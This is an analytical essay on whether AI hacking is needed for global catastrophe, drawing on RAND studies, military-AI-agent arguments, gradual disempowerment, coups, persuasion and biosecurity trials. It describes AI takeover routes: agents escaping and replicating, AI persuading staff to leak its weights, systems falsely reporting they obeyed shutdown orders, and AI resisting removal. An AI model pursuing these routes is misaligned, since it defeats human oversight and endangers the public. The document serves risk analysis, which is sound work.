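| Disabled per day | Restored per day | Share out of action |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 2% |
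| 10% | 50% | 17% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 10% | 2% | 83% |

The model's numbers are all invented. In it, attacking ten times as fast raises the share of systems out of action from 2% to 17%, which is serious but leaves most of them working. If repairs are very slow, the same attack disables 83%. Repairs are slowest when machinery has to be replaced, because some large electrical equipment is made to order and can take more than a year to arrive. An attacker who can only wipe computers therefore gains less from speed than one who can also break machines. Hackers have seldom managed to break machines. The model also assumes that the AI never runs out of flaws to exploit and that staff can't run anything by hand.

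Bahrami and colleagues accept that AI will help defenders too, and that nobody has published a complete example of a strategic cyberattack that relied on AI. One lead author works at Dreadnode, which develops AI for hacking, and the other at Cisco, which sells security products, so they may have a commercial reason to take the threat seriously. Saxe is less certain. He thinks large numbers of AI agents, combined with a conventional military operation, might make cyberwarfare important for the first time, but says it is too early to argue strongly either way.

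### Military AI cyber agents

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, go further. They argue that a military hacking agent could escape human control and cause a catastrophe without being superintelligent. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI tools can already help with nearly every stage of a cyberattack, from studying the target to staying hidden in its network.
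2. Developers will combine these tools under an "operations module", which plans the attack and directs the other tools without human help.
3. States will build such agents and aim them at electricity, fuel and water supplies, because a threat to civilians gives them leverage. A small state might also want a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its government.
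4. States will fear falling behind their rivals, and will deploy the agents before testing them properly.
5. An agent will escape during development or go wrong in use. It will spread copies of itself, divide its program among many machines, and replace any parts that defenders remove.
6. The agent will remain hidden across the internet and attack infrastructure from time to time. Getting rid of it completely could mean rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

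An important advantage of this argument over most stories of AI takeover is that the agent doesn't need to want power or develop a hostile goal by accident. A state has already given it the goal of attacking infrastructure, and it only has to pursue that goal at the wrong time or against the wrong people.

Dubber and Lazar consider the operations module the weakest part of the technical case. They described a reliable one as possible but not established. AISI's later results make it more plausible, since a model that completes a 32-step attack has to plan and coordinate the steps itself. But choosing which real power stations to attack, and when, is a much less clearly defined task than reaching a target set by a test's designers.

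Dubber and Lazar answer three objections. One is that AI agents are too brittle to operate for long without people, particularly when an enemy is trying to confuse them. They reply that software can interpret computer networks more easily than the physical world, because messages follow fixed formats. They also point out that NotPetya and another piece of malware, WannaCry, spread around the world in 2017 and together did more than $14 billion in damage, although neither could adapt to its surroundings. These attacks show that malware can spread widely without adapting, but not that an agent could keep a power grid down while engineers were trying to restore it, which would require responding to what they do.

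Another objection is that a large AI model could not copy itself around the internet without somebody noticing the traffic. Dubber and Lazar list several cases in which thieves moved hundreds of gigabytes of data without being detected quickly. They add that an agent could put its main program only on machines with plenty of spare computing power, and much smaller programs elsewhere. But a thief has to get the data out only once, while the parts of a divided AI must keep communicating for as long as it runs. Dubber and Lazar admit that slow connections would limit such an agent's performance, and the model that Zhou and Freeman divided among TV boxes was slow.

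Dubber and Lazar doubt the remaining objection, that states could agree to ban such agents, because software is cheap and easy to copy, and a state can't prove what hacking tools it has without making them useless. They cite the Shadow Brokers, a group that published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. Criminals and other states soon reused them.

Dubber and Lazar's argument is least complete at the end. They explain in detail how an agent might survive, but they don't estimate how many people would die or how long it would take to restore essential services by hand. The only attack they describe from start to finish is on an election. Their threshold for catastrophe is also lower than Sotala's. It starts at about the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed roughly 230,000 people, while Sotala's requires about 43 times as many deaths.

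Dubber and Lazar recommend that operators divide their networks into separate sections, keep manual controls, and maintain backups that don't rely on computers. If these measures worked, the agent could still be in thousands of computers but would do much less physical harm, so the damage depends heavily on how well operators have prepared. Dubber and Lazar make a reasonable case that hacking could be sufficient for long and repeated disruption in places without such backups, but they don't establish that it would be sufficient for ten million deaths.

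### From disruption to mass death

To kill ten million people, a blackout affecting 500 million would have to kill one in fifty of them, more than twice the share of people who die from all causes in an ordinary year. A blackout of a few days would not come close to that toll, but one that lasted for months might if essential services failed and other countries could not send enough help.

An AI could make each of these failures more likely by hacking ports, payment systems and emergency communications as well as the grid. But it could not control everything people did in response. They could ration fuel, run pumps from generators, carry water by truck, or leave the area. The number of deaths would therefore depend heavily on how well the affected countries had prepared and whether enough of the world escaped the attack to help.

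Hacking a weapon would require fewer steps, because a weapon is already designed to kill. If an AI broke into the systems that control nuclear weapons and started a nuclear war, more than ten million people might die within a day. Hacking could then be sufficient for a catastrophe, given many background conditions, such as that the warheads exist, they are ready to launch, and a false command or warning could set them off. These conditions would supply nearly all the destructive power. Dubber and Lazar note that nuclear-armed states have said they prefer to keep AI out of launch decisions. Such a policy limits authorised access, but it prevents a hack only if the computers are also secure.

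### RAND's study of human extinction

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, have examined whether an AI could go further and kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of three hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove this hypothesis. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would want to.

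They considered three methods:

- **Nuclear war.** Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could probably not cause extinction even by launching all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. There are too few to hit everyone or to contaminate all farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.
- **Pathogens.** The team considered this a plausible threat, but could not decide how likely it was. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them.
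- **Greenhouse gases.** Ordinary climate change would not make the whole planet uninhabitable. A few hundred megatons of much more powerful gases could, if an AI managed to have them produced without anyone stopping it.

Extinction would require far more deaths than Sotala's threshold for a catastrophe. A disease would have to kill about 99.99996% of eight billion people to leave only 3,000 alive, but it would pass Sotala's threshold by killing about one person in 800. The conclusion about nuclear war therefore gives no reason to dismiss the risk of a catastrophe in the wider sense, and Vermeer himself says such a war would be cataclysmic.

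The full report is more cautious in places. According to the extracts in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), it calls the greenhouse gas scenario a true extinction threat, but says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it. It also warns that an attacker might combine methods, such as using nuclear weapons against survivors of a pandemic.

The researchers identified four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction, and concluded that it would fail if it lacked any of them. Hacking could supply only part of the list:

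| What the AI needs | How far hacking would help |
|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | Not at all |
| Control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants | It is one way to get control |
| The ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing | It could hide evidence, but not persuade anyone |
| The ability to keep going without humans to maintain it | It could take over machines, but they would have to be capable of the work |

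Hacking matters most for controlling physical systems, but even there an AI could cause a catastrophe without it. The RAND report describes three ways AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government might deliberately include AI in its decisions. An AI might deceive the people who have authority to launch, using propaganda or false technical data. Or it might take control without permission, most likely through a computer connection. Only the last necessarily involves hacking, though an AI might also have to hack a sensor to falsify its data. In the greenhouse gas scenario, an AI would not need to hack a chemical company's factories if the company put it in charge of them.

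If the four requirements are right, hacking alone is not enough to cause extinction, however good an AI is at it. An AI that had taken over every computer in the world would still lose its power supply when the people who maintain the power stations died. It would have to wait until robots could do that maintenance, or persuade some people to keep working for it.

Critics of the study object that extinction is the wrong threshold, because people who seize power rarely do so by killing everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. An AI might gain control of humanity in a similar way. It could then take as long as it liked to cause extinction by any method it chose, such as ordering people to build weapons or kill one another. The critics also doubt that an AI would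 limit itself to three methods its opponents had thought of, and point out that it could hire people for tasks that RAND expected robots to do.

The criticism is a good reason not to treat RAND's verdicts as an estimate of existential risk, since a permanent loss of control is an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. But it doesn't show that hacking is sufficient. The Netherlands surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could clearly bomb other cities. An AI that could only hack might make a frightening threat, but governments could respond by disconnecting equipment and repairing the damage. To keep control, the AI would need a way to enforce its orders, such as weapons, loyal followers or a population that could no longer do without it. One defender of RAND adds that control doesn't make nuclear weapons any deadlier, and that RAND deliberately chose a narrow question.

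### Robots and the problem of recovery

Hacking could come closer to being enough to cause a catastrophe on its own as more machines connect to the internet. RAND has warned that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". An AI that took control of capable robots could use force, and perhaps maintain its own equipment, without having to persuade anyone. The same hacking skill would do much less harm in a world without such robots. RAND also thinks that existing security practices for these machines could reduce the danger if people applied them properly.

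Another RAND project explored how a government might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called "Robot Insurgency". A total of 50 people played senior officials advising the president. About a third were current or former US government officials, and the rest were mostly analysts.

The exercise's scenario began with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, which killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. At first, nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which had spread around the world and started to take over factories.

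The players found that their best response depended on who had attacked. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation, but if the attackers were rogue AI agents, they wanted China's help to shut down networks and stop the agents from spreading. It would be hard to do both, so an AI that hid its identity for even a week could delay the response considerably without doing any more physical damage.

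The players also had trouble deciding what to switch off. They wanted to disconnect the most dangerous machines and protect the most important infrastructure, but they didn't know which systems were vulnerable and doubted that the government could organise a large shutdown. Many of the machines belonged to private companies, and some came from manufacturers abroad. The players expected a shutdown to have serious social and economic effects. Cutting off water or electricity to stop an attack could cause some of the same harm as the attack itself.

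Many players thought it might be almost impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread as far as the scenario described. This reflects how prepared they thought the government was, but it isn't evidence about whether AI agents could spread that far, because the designers of the exercise had decided that in advance. The designers had also set the number of deaths, and even that number would have to be about 385,000 times higher to reach ten million.

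The exercise is therefore some evidence for the final step, in which society fails to recover, but not for the earlier steps, which were assumed. The players mainly suggested backup systems for critical infrastructure, secure communications, shutdown switches built into machines, and a plan for using them. All of these would have to be in place before an attack, and none would require the government to know in advance who the attacker would be.

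## Catastrophes that need no hacking

In RAND's exercise, AI agents broke into other people's robots and factories, but the owners of such machines might also put an AI in charge of them. Four routes to catastrophe work in roughly this way, with something other than hacking replacing the break-in that an AI would normally need.

| Route | Step that would normally be hacking | What takes its place |
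|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Taking over companies, infrastructure and government offices | People hand over the work because AI does it better or more cheaply |
| Delegated force | Taking over weapons and the systems that command them | Commanders or officials give AI control |
| Persuasion | Getting into locked systems; stealing money and secrets | People with access, money or authority choose to help |
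| Biological misuse | Stealing research or taking over a laboratory's equipment | A person does the laboratory work with an AI's advice |

Researchers have run experiments on parts of the last two routes, while the case for the first two rests on reasoning about incentives and on comparisons with history.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI ever tried to seize power. Governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting or choosing what to buy, and perhaps more because these institutions can't work without people. A government that needs soldiers, taxpayers and clerks has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate.

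The economy is the clearest example. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output in the United States, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Companies make what households want because households have money, and households have money mainly because companies need their work. If AI did the work instead, the process might run as follows:

1. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that let AI make the decisions, so even reluctant managers hand over control.
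2. Households earn less and have less to spend. Companies turn to customers who still have money, including other businesses run by AI.
3. Governments collect most of their tax from AI-run companies, and have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them.
4. States automate their armies, police and courts to keep up with rivals. Officials no longer depend on human staff who might refuse an order.
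5. People no longer have the means to reverse any of this.

An AI that wanted to run a power company would normally have to start by breaking in, but in this scenario the company puts it in charge. Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* described a similar shift in 2016, in which owners automate to save money until AI systems control large parts of society. Sotala worried that such systems might not stay docile. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the economy as a whole could stop serving people even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

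People could lose influence over the economy through ordinary competition, without anyone being forced to automate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI-run and human-run firms start with equal sales, and that sales grow by 10% a year at AI-run firms and 3% at human-run firms. After 30 years, the human-run firms sell 2.4 times as much as at the start, but their share of the market has fallen from 50% to 12%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but have little influence over what the economy does.

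They also describe an absolute version, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't meet their basic needs. Chin models a similar path, in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses that leave people unable to afford to survive. Only the absolute version could kill ten million people, but the relative version would still be an existential catastrophe if it were permanent.

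Using one institution to correct another can move the problem somewhere else. If a government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments tend to be less accountable to their citizens. The comparison supports only part of the argument, since the rulers of those countries still need human soldiers and officials.

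Close supervision might not help either, because the AI systems would do too much work too fast for people to follow. Kulveit and colleagues credit this point to a 2019 work by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose essay *What Failure Looks Like* is a well-known early account of a gradual loss of control.

The argument depends on how far automation goes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption. This matters because workers would keep some bargaining power as long as AI needed them for anything important. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the early tasks, and collapse only as automation nears completion. If progress stopped halfway, workers in that model might be better off than before. The model also suggests that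 people would see the least reason to object while they still had the most power to do so.

### Force that people hand over

An AI that controlled an army could cause a catastrophe much faster. It would normally have to hack the army's weapons or command systems, but generals may give it control because they fear losing to an enemy whose weapons don't wait for human decisions. Rulers also have a reason to give it control, because human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and an army angry with its ruler can overthrow him or stand by while others do.

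A misaligned AI could then use its weapons for its own purposes. People could also use an obedient AI to take over a country. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists four ways to capture an AI-run military: political subversion, backdoors, instructions that insiders put into the systems, and cyber-warfare. Cyber-warfare is hacking, and using a backdoor usually is too, but political subversion and insiders' instructions don't have to involve it. A politician can gain legal command of the armed forces and abuse it, and an engineer whose job is to write the systems' instructions already has access to the systems.

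Coups have traditionally needed many helpers, and each one is a risk to the rest. Suppose that every member of a plot has an independent 0.5% chance of informing the authorities. If the plot needs 1,000 people, the chance that nobody informs is

0.995^1000 = 0.7%.

If AI systems replace all but ten of them, the chance is 95%. These numbers are invented, but they show how AI could make a coup easier without breaking into anything.

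*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers at an AI company receive unrestricted access to its next system. Nobody oversees what they do with it, and they gradually start using it to gain power for themselves. They don't have to steal the system, though outsiders attempting the same thing would.

Plotters who controlled an AI would still have to gain control of the state. If the government already relied on the company's systems, they might have enough access. Otherwise they would need to win over officials, build weapons, or hack. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who have studied how a small group could seize power with AI, include cyber-offence among the abilities that would help. A coup can therefore succeed without hacking only if the plotters' authorised access gives them control of enough of the country's armed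 forces, or if the rest of the armed forces don't intervene.

People who start a coup may also lose control of it. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong forum post, points out that the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. A misaligned AI could then keep the power for itself. The commenter concedes that if an AI took over a country and handed it to the person who had asked, this would be some evidence that its developers had aligned it.

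A coup in one country would be a global catastrophe only if it led to mass killing, or spread and became permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers an extreme case in which nearly all the world's power ends up with one country, one company or even one person. Some of the methods it describes are legal, such as filing patents on an unprecedented scale or using a temporary lead to influence international regulation. AI could also make a dictatorship last longer, because a ruler whose machines ran the state would need to keep fewer supporters happy.

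### Persuasion

If an AI could talk people into giving it whatever it wanted, it would never have to hack anything. The best evidence about this ability comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments. The researchers had published their plans for the experiments in advance.

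In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The best of them could win £1,000.

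| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but didn't significantly improve their results. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, AI persuaded 48% to support it, while the different groups of humans persuaded 24–34%.

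In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7p over the control group, and an AI increased it by 21p.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants largely could not tell which claims were false.

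When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating, about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations. The follow-up wasn't part of the original plan, but its results are more relevant to a takeover than the immediate ones, because an AI that persuades people to give it power needs them to stay persuaded.

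These results fall far short of what it would take to sway a state. At the participants' rate of about £12 an hour, paying 50 million people for a 14-minute conversation each would cost £140 million. A rich company could afford that, but if the results carried over, average opinion several months later would have moved by about two points out of 100. The participants had also volunteered for a survey and heard from only one side, whereas a government considering whether to give up power would hear from people with strong reasons to object. An AI could also lose much of its advantage if a minister spoke to it aloud, because the minister might take in its claims no faster than a human adviser's.

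An AI also has to reach the people it wants to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues note that many platforms make users prove who they are, which could keep an AI away from its targets. Without hacking, it would have to use channels open to it. This may be a small obstacle for the most popular chatbots, since hundreds of millions of people already talk to them every week. Their developers could influence public debate just by deciding which positions the chatbots will argue for.

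Persuasion could more plausibly replace hacking in one step of a catastrophe than cause the whole catastrophe by itself. An AI trying to get a copy of its own weights may need to persuade only one employee out of hundreds, and only for an afternoon. To rule a country by persuasion alone, it would have to keep millions of people persuaded for years, or use their temporary support to gain more lasting power, such as control of the police.

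### Biological misuse

An AI could help someone who intends to kill people start an epidemic just by answering their questions, without any hacking. The AI needn't be misaligned, because it may simply be doing what it is told. The person would still have to provide a laboratory and do the physical work, so the danger depends largely on how much the AI's knowledge helps them.

The largest public trial so far suggests that AI made only a modest difference for beginners. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with little laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that stood in for stages of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, with some of the models' safety filters switched off, and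 the other 76 to use only the internet.

The main outcome was success at all three central tasks, which four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) achieved. So few people succeeded that the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they found, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

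Other measurements suggest some benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant in the full group. They also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

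The trial could overstate the danger because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised separate steps instead of completing a whole project. A real attacker would also need a disease that spread and killed, which the trial didn't test. But the trial could also understate the danger, because the AI models date from mid-2025 and most participants were beginners at using them for this kind of work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The result is also weak evidence about trained biologists, whom other researchers have found to work faster with AI.

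The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. This is consistent with the trial's finding of no significant effect, because neither the companies' tests nor the trial established whether the danger exists.

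Of the four routes, a pathogen attack has the least to do with computers. If RAND's researchers are right that pathogens are a plausible extinction threat, perfect computer security would leave most of that danger in place. Prevention would depend more on laboratories, suppliers and public health services. The evidence that AI has made such an attack much easier for beginners is still weak.

### When people try to take power back

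One objection is that even if people give an AI control, it will need to hack later if they try to take that control back. For example, if a power company removes its AI from the control room and cancels its passwords, the AI can return only by breaking in or by getting someone to help it.

An AI that keeps running after its owners withdraw permission strictly meets the definition of hacking, even if nobody has locked it out. But it needs no hacking skill to ignore an order that changes nothing in the machine. The objection applies only if people put up a technical barrier that the AI has to defeat. They might not do so, or might do so too late, for several reasons.

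**People may depend on AI too much to switch it off.** If AI systems ran food deliveries, payments and hospitals, disconnecting them all at once could kill people. A country that gave up AI alone would also fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies would use their growing wealth to turn politics and public opinion against any attempt to give up AI.

This reply is weaker if people act early or withdraw gradually. A society that can't do without AI for a week might still be able to retrain its engineers and replace the systems over ten years. Dependence protects the AI only if people also fail to agree on a long and expensive withdrawal. Such a failure is quite possible, but it is an untested prediction about politics.

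**The AI may already control the police and the army.** Popular revolt has been a last resort against bad governments, and AI could remove that option by predicting unrest and stopping it early. An AI that already commands the weapons doesn't need to hack them to put down a revolt. Stopping the AI then depends on whether someone outside its control can disable the weapons. If officials have kept a separate shutdown switch that works, the AI has to hack it, seize it by force or persuade the officials not to use it. In a coup by humans, the plotters may be the people with the authority to use the switch.

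**Many AI systems may act together.** People can use one AI system to lock out another only if the first cooperates. Suppose a government tells the AI that manages its networks to cut off the AI that runs its drones. If the first system refuses, or falsely reports that it has obeyed, the second keeps its access and neither has hacked anything. For the same reason, a takeover inside an AI company needs less hacking as its agents gain authority. But to act together, the systems would need compatible goals and a way to communicate. Systems from different developers might not share any goals, and people could use the systems that still obey them against the others.

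**Much of the harm may be done before anyone can react.** An epidemic may have reached several countries by the time doctors recognise it, and switching off the AI whose advice helped cause it would not stop it. A misused arsenal could kill millions in hours. Speed helps much less if an AI is trying to stay in power, because people who survive the first attack can organise a response.

The objection therefore affects the routes differently.

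| Route | Would the AI need to hack when people resist? |
|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Possibly, if people act while they can still manage without AI; probably not after that |
| Delegated force, used by a misaligned AI | Yes, if people outside its control have a shutdown system that works and they can't be persuaded or stopped by force |
| Delegated force, used by plotters with legal command | Not against forces they already command; possibly against the rest |
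| Persuasion | Yes, unless the AI has used its influence to gain a more lasting kind of power |
| Biological misuse | Not to cause mass death; possibly to gain control afterwards |

The objection is strongest against persuasion, because opinions drift back even without organised resistance, and weakest against biological misuse. For gradual disempowerment and delegated force, its strength depends on choices people make before a crisis, such as whether to keep manual controls and trained staff. If they do keep them, an AI may need to hack to stay in charge.

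### What a human planner can supply

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems that can make plans and understand what they could do with power. One could reply that an AI with neither ability could still help cause a catastrophe, because a person could do the planning. For example, an intelligence agency might have a system that is excellent at analysis and manipulation but never acts on its own initiative. The agency's officers could choose the targets, decide when to act and hide the operation from outsiders. Stuxnet's makers likewise supplied all the strategy, since the program had no aims of its own.

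A person can give an AI a password, a laboratory or command of a drone fleet, so people who already have the access an AI needs could use it to cause a catastrophe even if it can't break into computers. This could also happen sooner than a catastrophe that an AI plans itself, because the AI wouldn't need to be as capable.

But people are limited by their access, skill and time. The executive in *AI Behind Closed Doors* has privileged access to a powerful system, which few others could get. The beginners in Hong and colleagues' trial worked for eight weeks, and most still failed, because advice from an AI didn't make up for their lack of practical skill. A human planner also has limited time, and so can direct fewer systems than an AI could coordinate by itself. The planner's messages, purchases and accomplices may leave evidence for the police. Most people also want to survive, so human planners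 are more likely to aim for power than for extinction.

A person can also do the hacking for an AI. If a government's hackers broke into a rival's command system and let an AI run it, the AI would not have hacked anything, but better computer security would still have prevented the result. This case shows that an AI may not need to be able to hack, but it doesn't show that the catastrophe could have happened without a break-in. Cases where an AI acts through a biologist who has their own laboratory, or a general who has lawful command, show both.

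## How hacking could bring catastrophe sooner, or delay it

Human hackers could bring an AI catastrophe closer even if no AI ever broke into a computer. If thieves copied a dangerous model and passed it to people who ran it carelessly, a disaster that might have come in ten years could come in five. But hacking could also delay a catastrophe. A break-in that ruined a rival's training run would hold up its next model, and an alarming attack that did little damage might persuade people to slow AI development.

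### Stolen models and stolen know-how

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why a model's weights are worth stealing. Training GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million, while running it cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief with the weights could therefore generate more than 11 trillion words for what the training cost. The thief would also need suitable hardware and a description of the model's structure, which RAND considers harder to protect than the weights. Nobody would then restrict or monitor how the thief used the model.

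RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing news reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The same study identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and defined five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study. According to *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, level 1 is enough to stop amateurs, level 3 defends against more advanced criminals and dishonest insiders, and level 5 defends the top target of a state's hackers.

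Two unnamed sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic are at level 3 or slightly below. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account of that report, says this leaves them exposed to spying by technically advanced states. Anthropic accepts that it needs to invest more in defending against such attackers, while OpenAI says it has many layers of protection. These reports are about how easily someone could steal the weights, and aren't evidence that anyone has.

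Theft could raise the risk of catastrophe by increasing the number of people who control a dangerous model. Suppose each holder had an independent 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The yearly risk would be 5.9% with three holders and 18.3% with ten. The 2% is invented, and real holders would differ greatly. A state might guard a stolen model as carefully as its developer did, while a criminal group might sell copies.

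How much sooner a theft would bring wide access depends on how long the model would otherwise have stayed exclusive. In AISI's hacking tests, open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones, so a theft might bring wide access forward by months. A theft would matter more if developers stopped publishing the weights of models they considered dangerous.

Rivals can also copy many of a model's abilities without getting its weights, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of doing this to its Claude models. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, some of them through over 3,500 accounts that it called fraudulent. If the accusation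 is correct, the copying relied on deception rather than on exploiting a flaw in Anthropic's computers, so it was a substitute for hacking in the narrow sense.

Thieves may also want developers' methods for building models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that stole two years' worth of methods could match its old performance with an eighth of the computing power.

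These methods are hard to protect because they exist in documents, conversations and employees' memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to get them, and the experts they consulted rated several that don't involve hacking as highly feasible even for weak attackers. A researcher might reveal something important in a casual conversation or a conference talk. Hacking can speed up the spread of know-how, but preventing hacking wouldn't stop these other leaks.

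### Races and the time needed to gather resources

Theft also reduces the leading company's advantage. A company that is a year ahead of its competitors can spend six months testing a new model and still release it first. If a competitor steals the model, the company may decide that it doesn't have time for the tests.

States might take even larger risks. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that officials in a race would accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of their AI if they thought they would otherwise fall behind a rival. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

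But theft could make a race less intense if it prevented anyone from getting far ahead. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that China might not feel it had to attack American AI projects if it could keep up by copying their models. Delaney adds, however, that China might lack the computing power to compete even with the same models. A leader that expected its models to be stolen would also gain less from racing. It is unclear whether these effects would outweigh the pressure to skip safety tests.

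An AI that could hack well would also gather resources faster. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face took hours, while even a talented human hacker would normally need a couple of weeks, according to unnamed sources in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. An escaped AI might steal money like North Korea, which Hendrycks and colleagues say has taken billions of dollars through hacking and cryptocurrency theft.

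This speed helps only with the steps that hacking can complete. If an AI needed 6 months to gather money and computers and then 18 months to develop a weapon, stealing the money and computers instantly would cut the total from 24 months to 18. Hacking would save more time if the AI could also steal the weapon's design.

### War through misread attacks

A cyberattack could start a war if the victim blamed the wrong country or mistook spying for preparation to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI may make attacks harder to trace, which would tempt states to carry them out and make it harder for victims to respond sensibly. Such a war could itself kill millions. It could also push governments to give AI systems control of weapons sooner.

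The attack on Hugging Face showed how an AI could create this kind of confusion. The company announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models had done it. Those five days of uncertainty did little harm, but a similar delay might do much more if an AI hacked a military command during a crisis and even the government of the AI's home country did not know where the attack came from.

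A government might also start a war because it overestimated its ability to hack. In the ChinaTalk interview, Joshua Saxe imagines a state spending up to a billion dollars to train an open-weight model as a cyberweapon, expecting it to enable a decisive surprise attack. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, worries that a leader looking for an excuse to go to war would believe the weapon could do this even if it didn't work. This danger depends on how well people think the AI can hack, so it could arise before the AI can hack that well.

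The historical record is more reassuring. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) considers a claim, collected by other researchers, that cyber conflicts have escalated within computer networks but not yet beyond them. Some researchers also describe hacking as a "pressure release valve" because it lets states hurt each other without using armies. But humans directed the operations in this record and could decide when to stop.

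### Sabotage as deterrence

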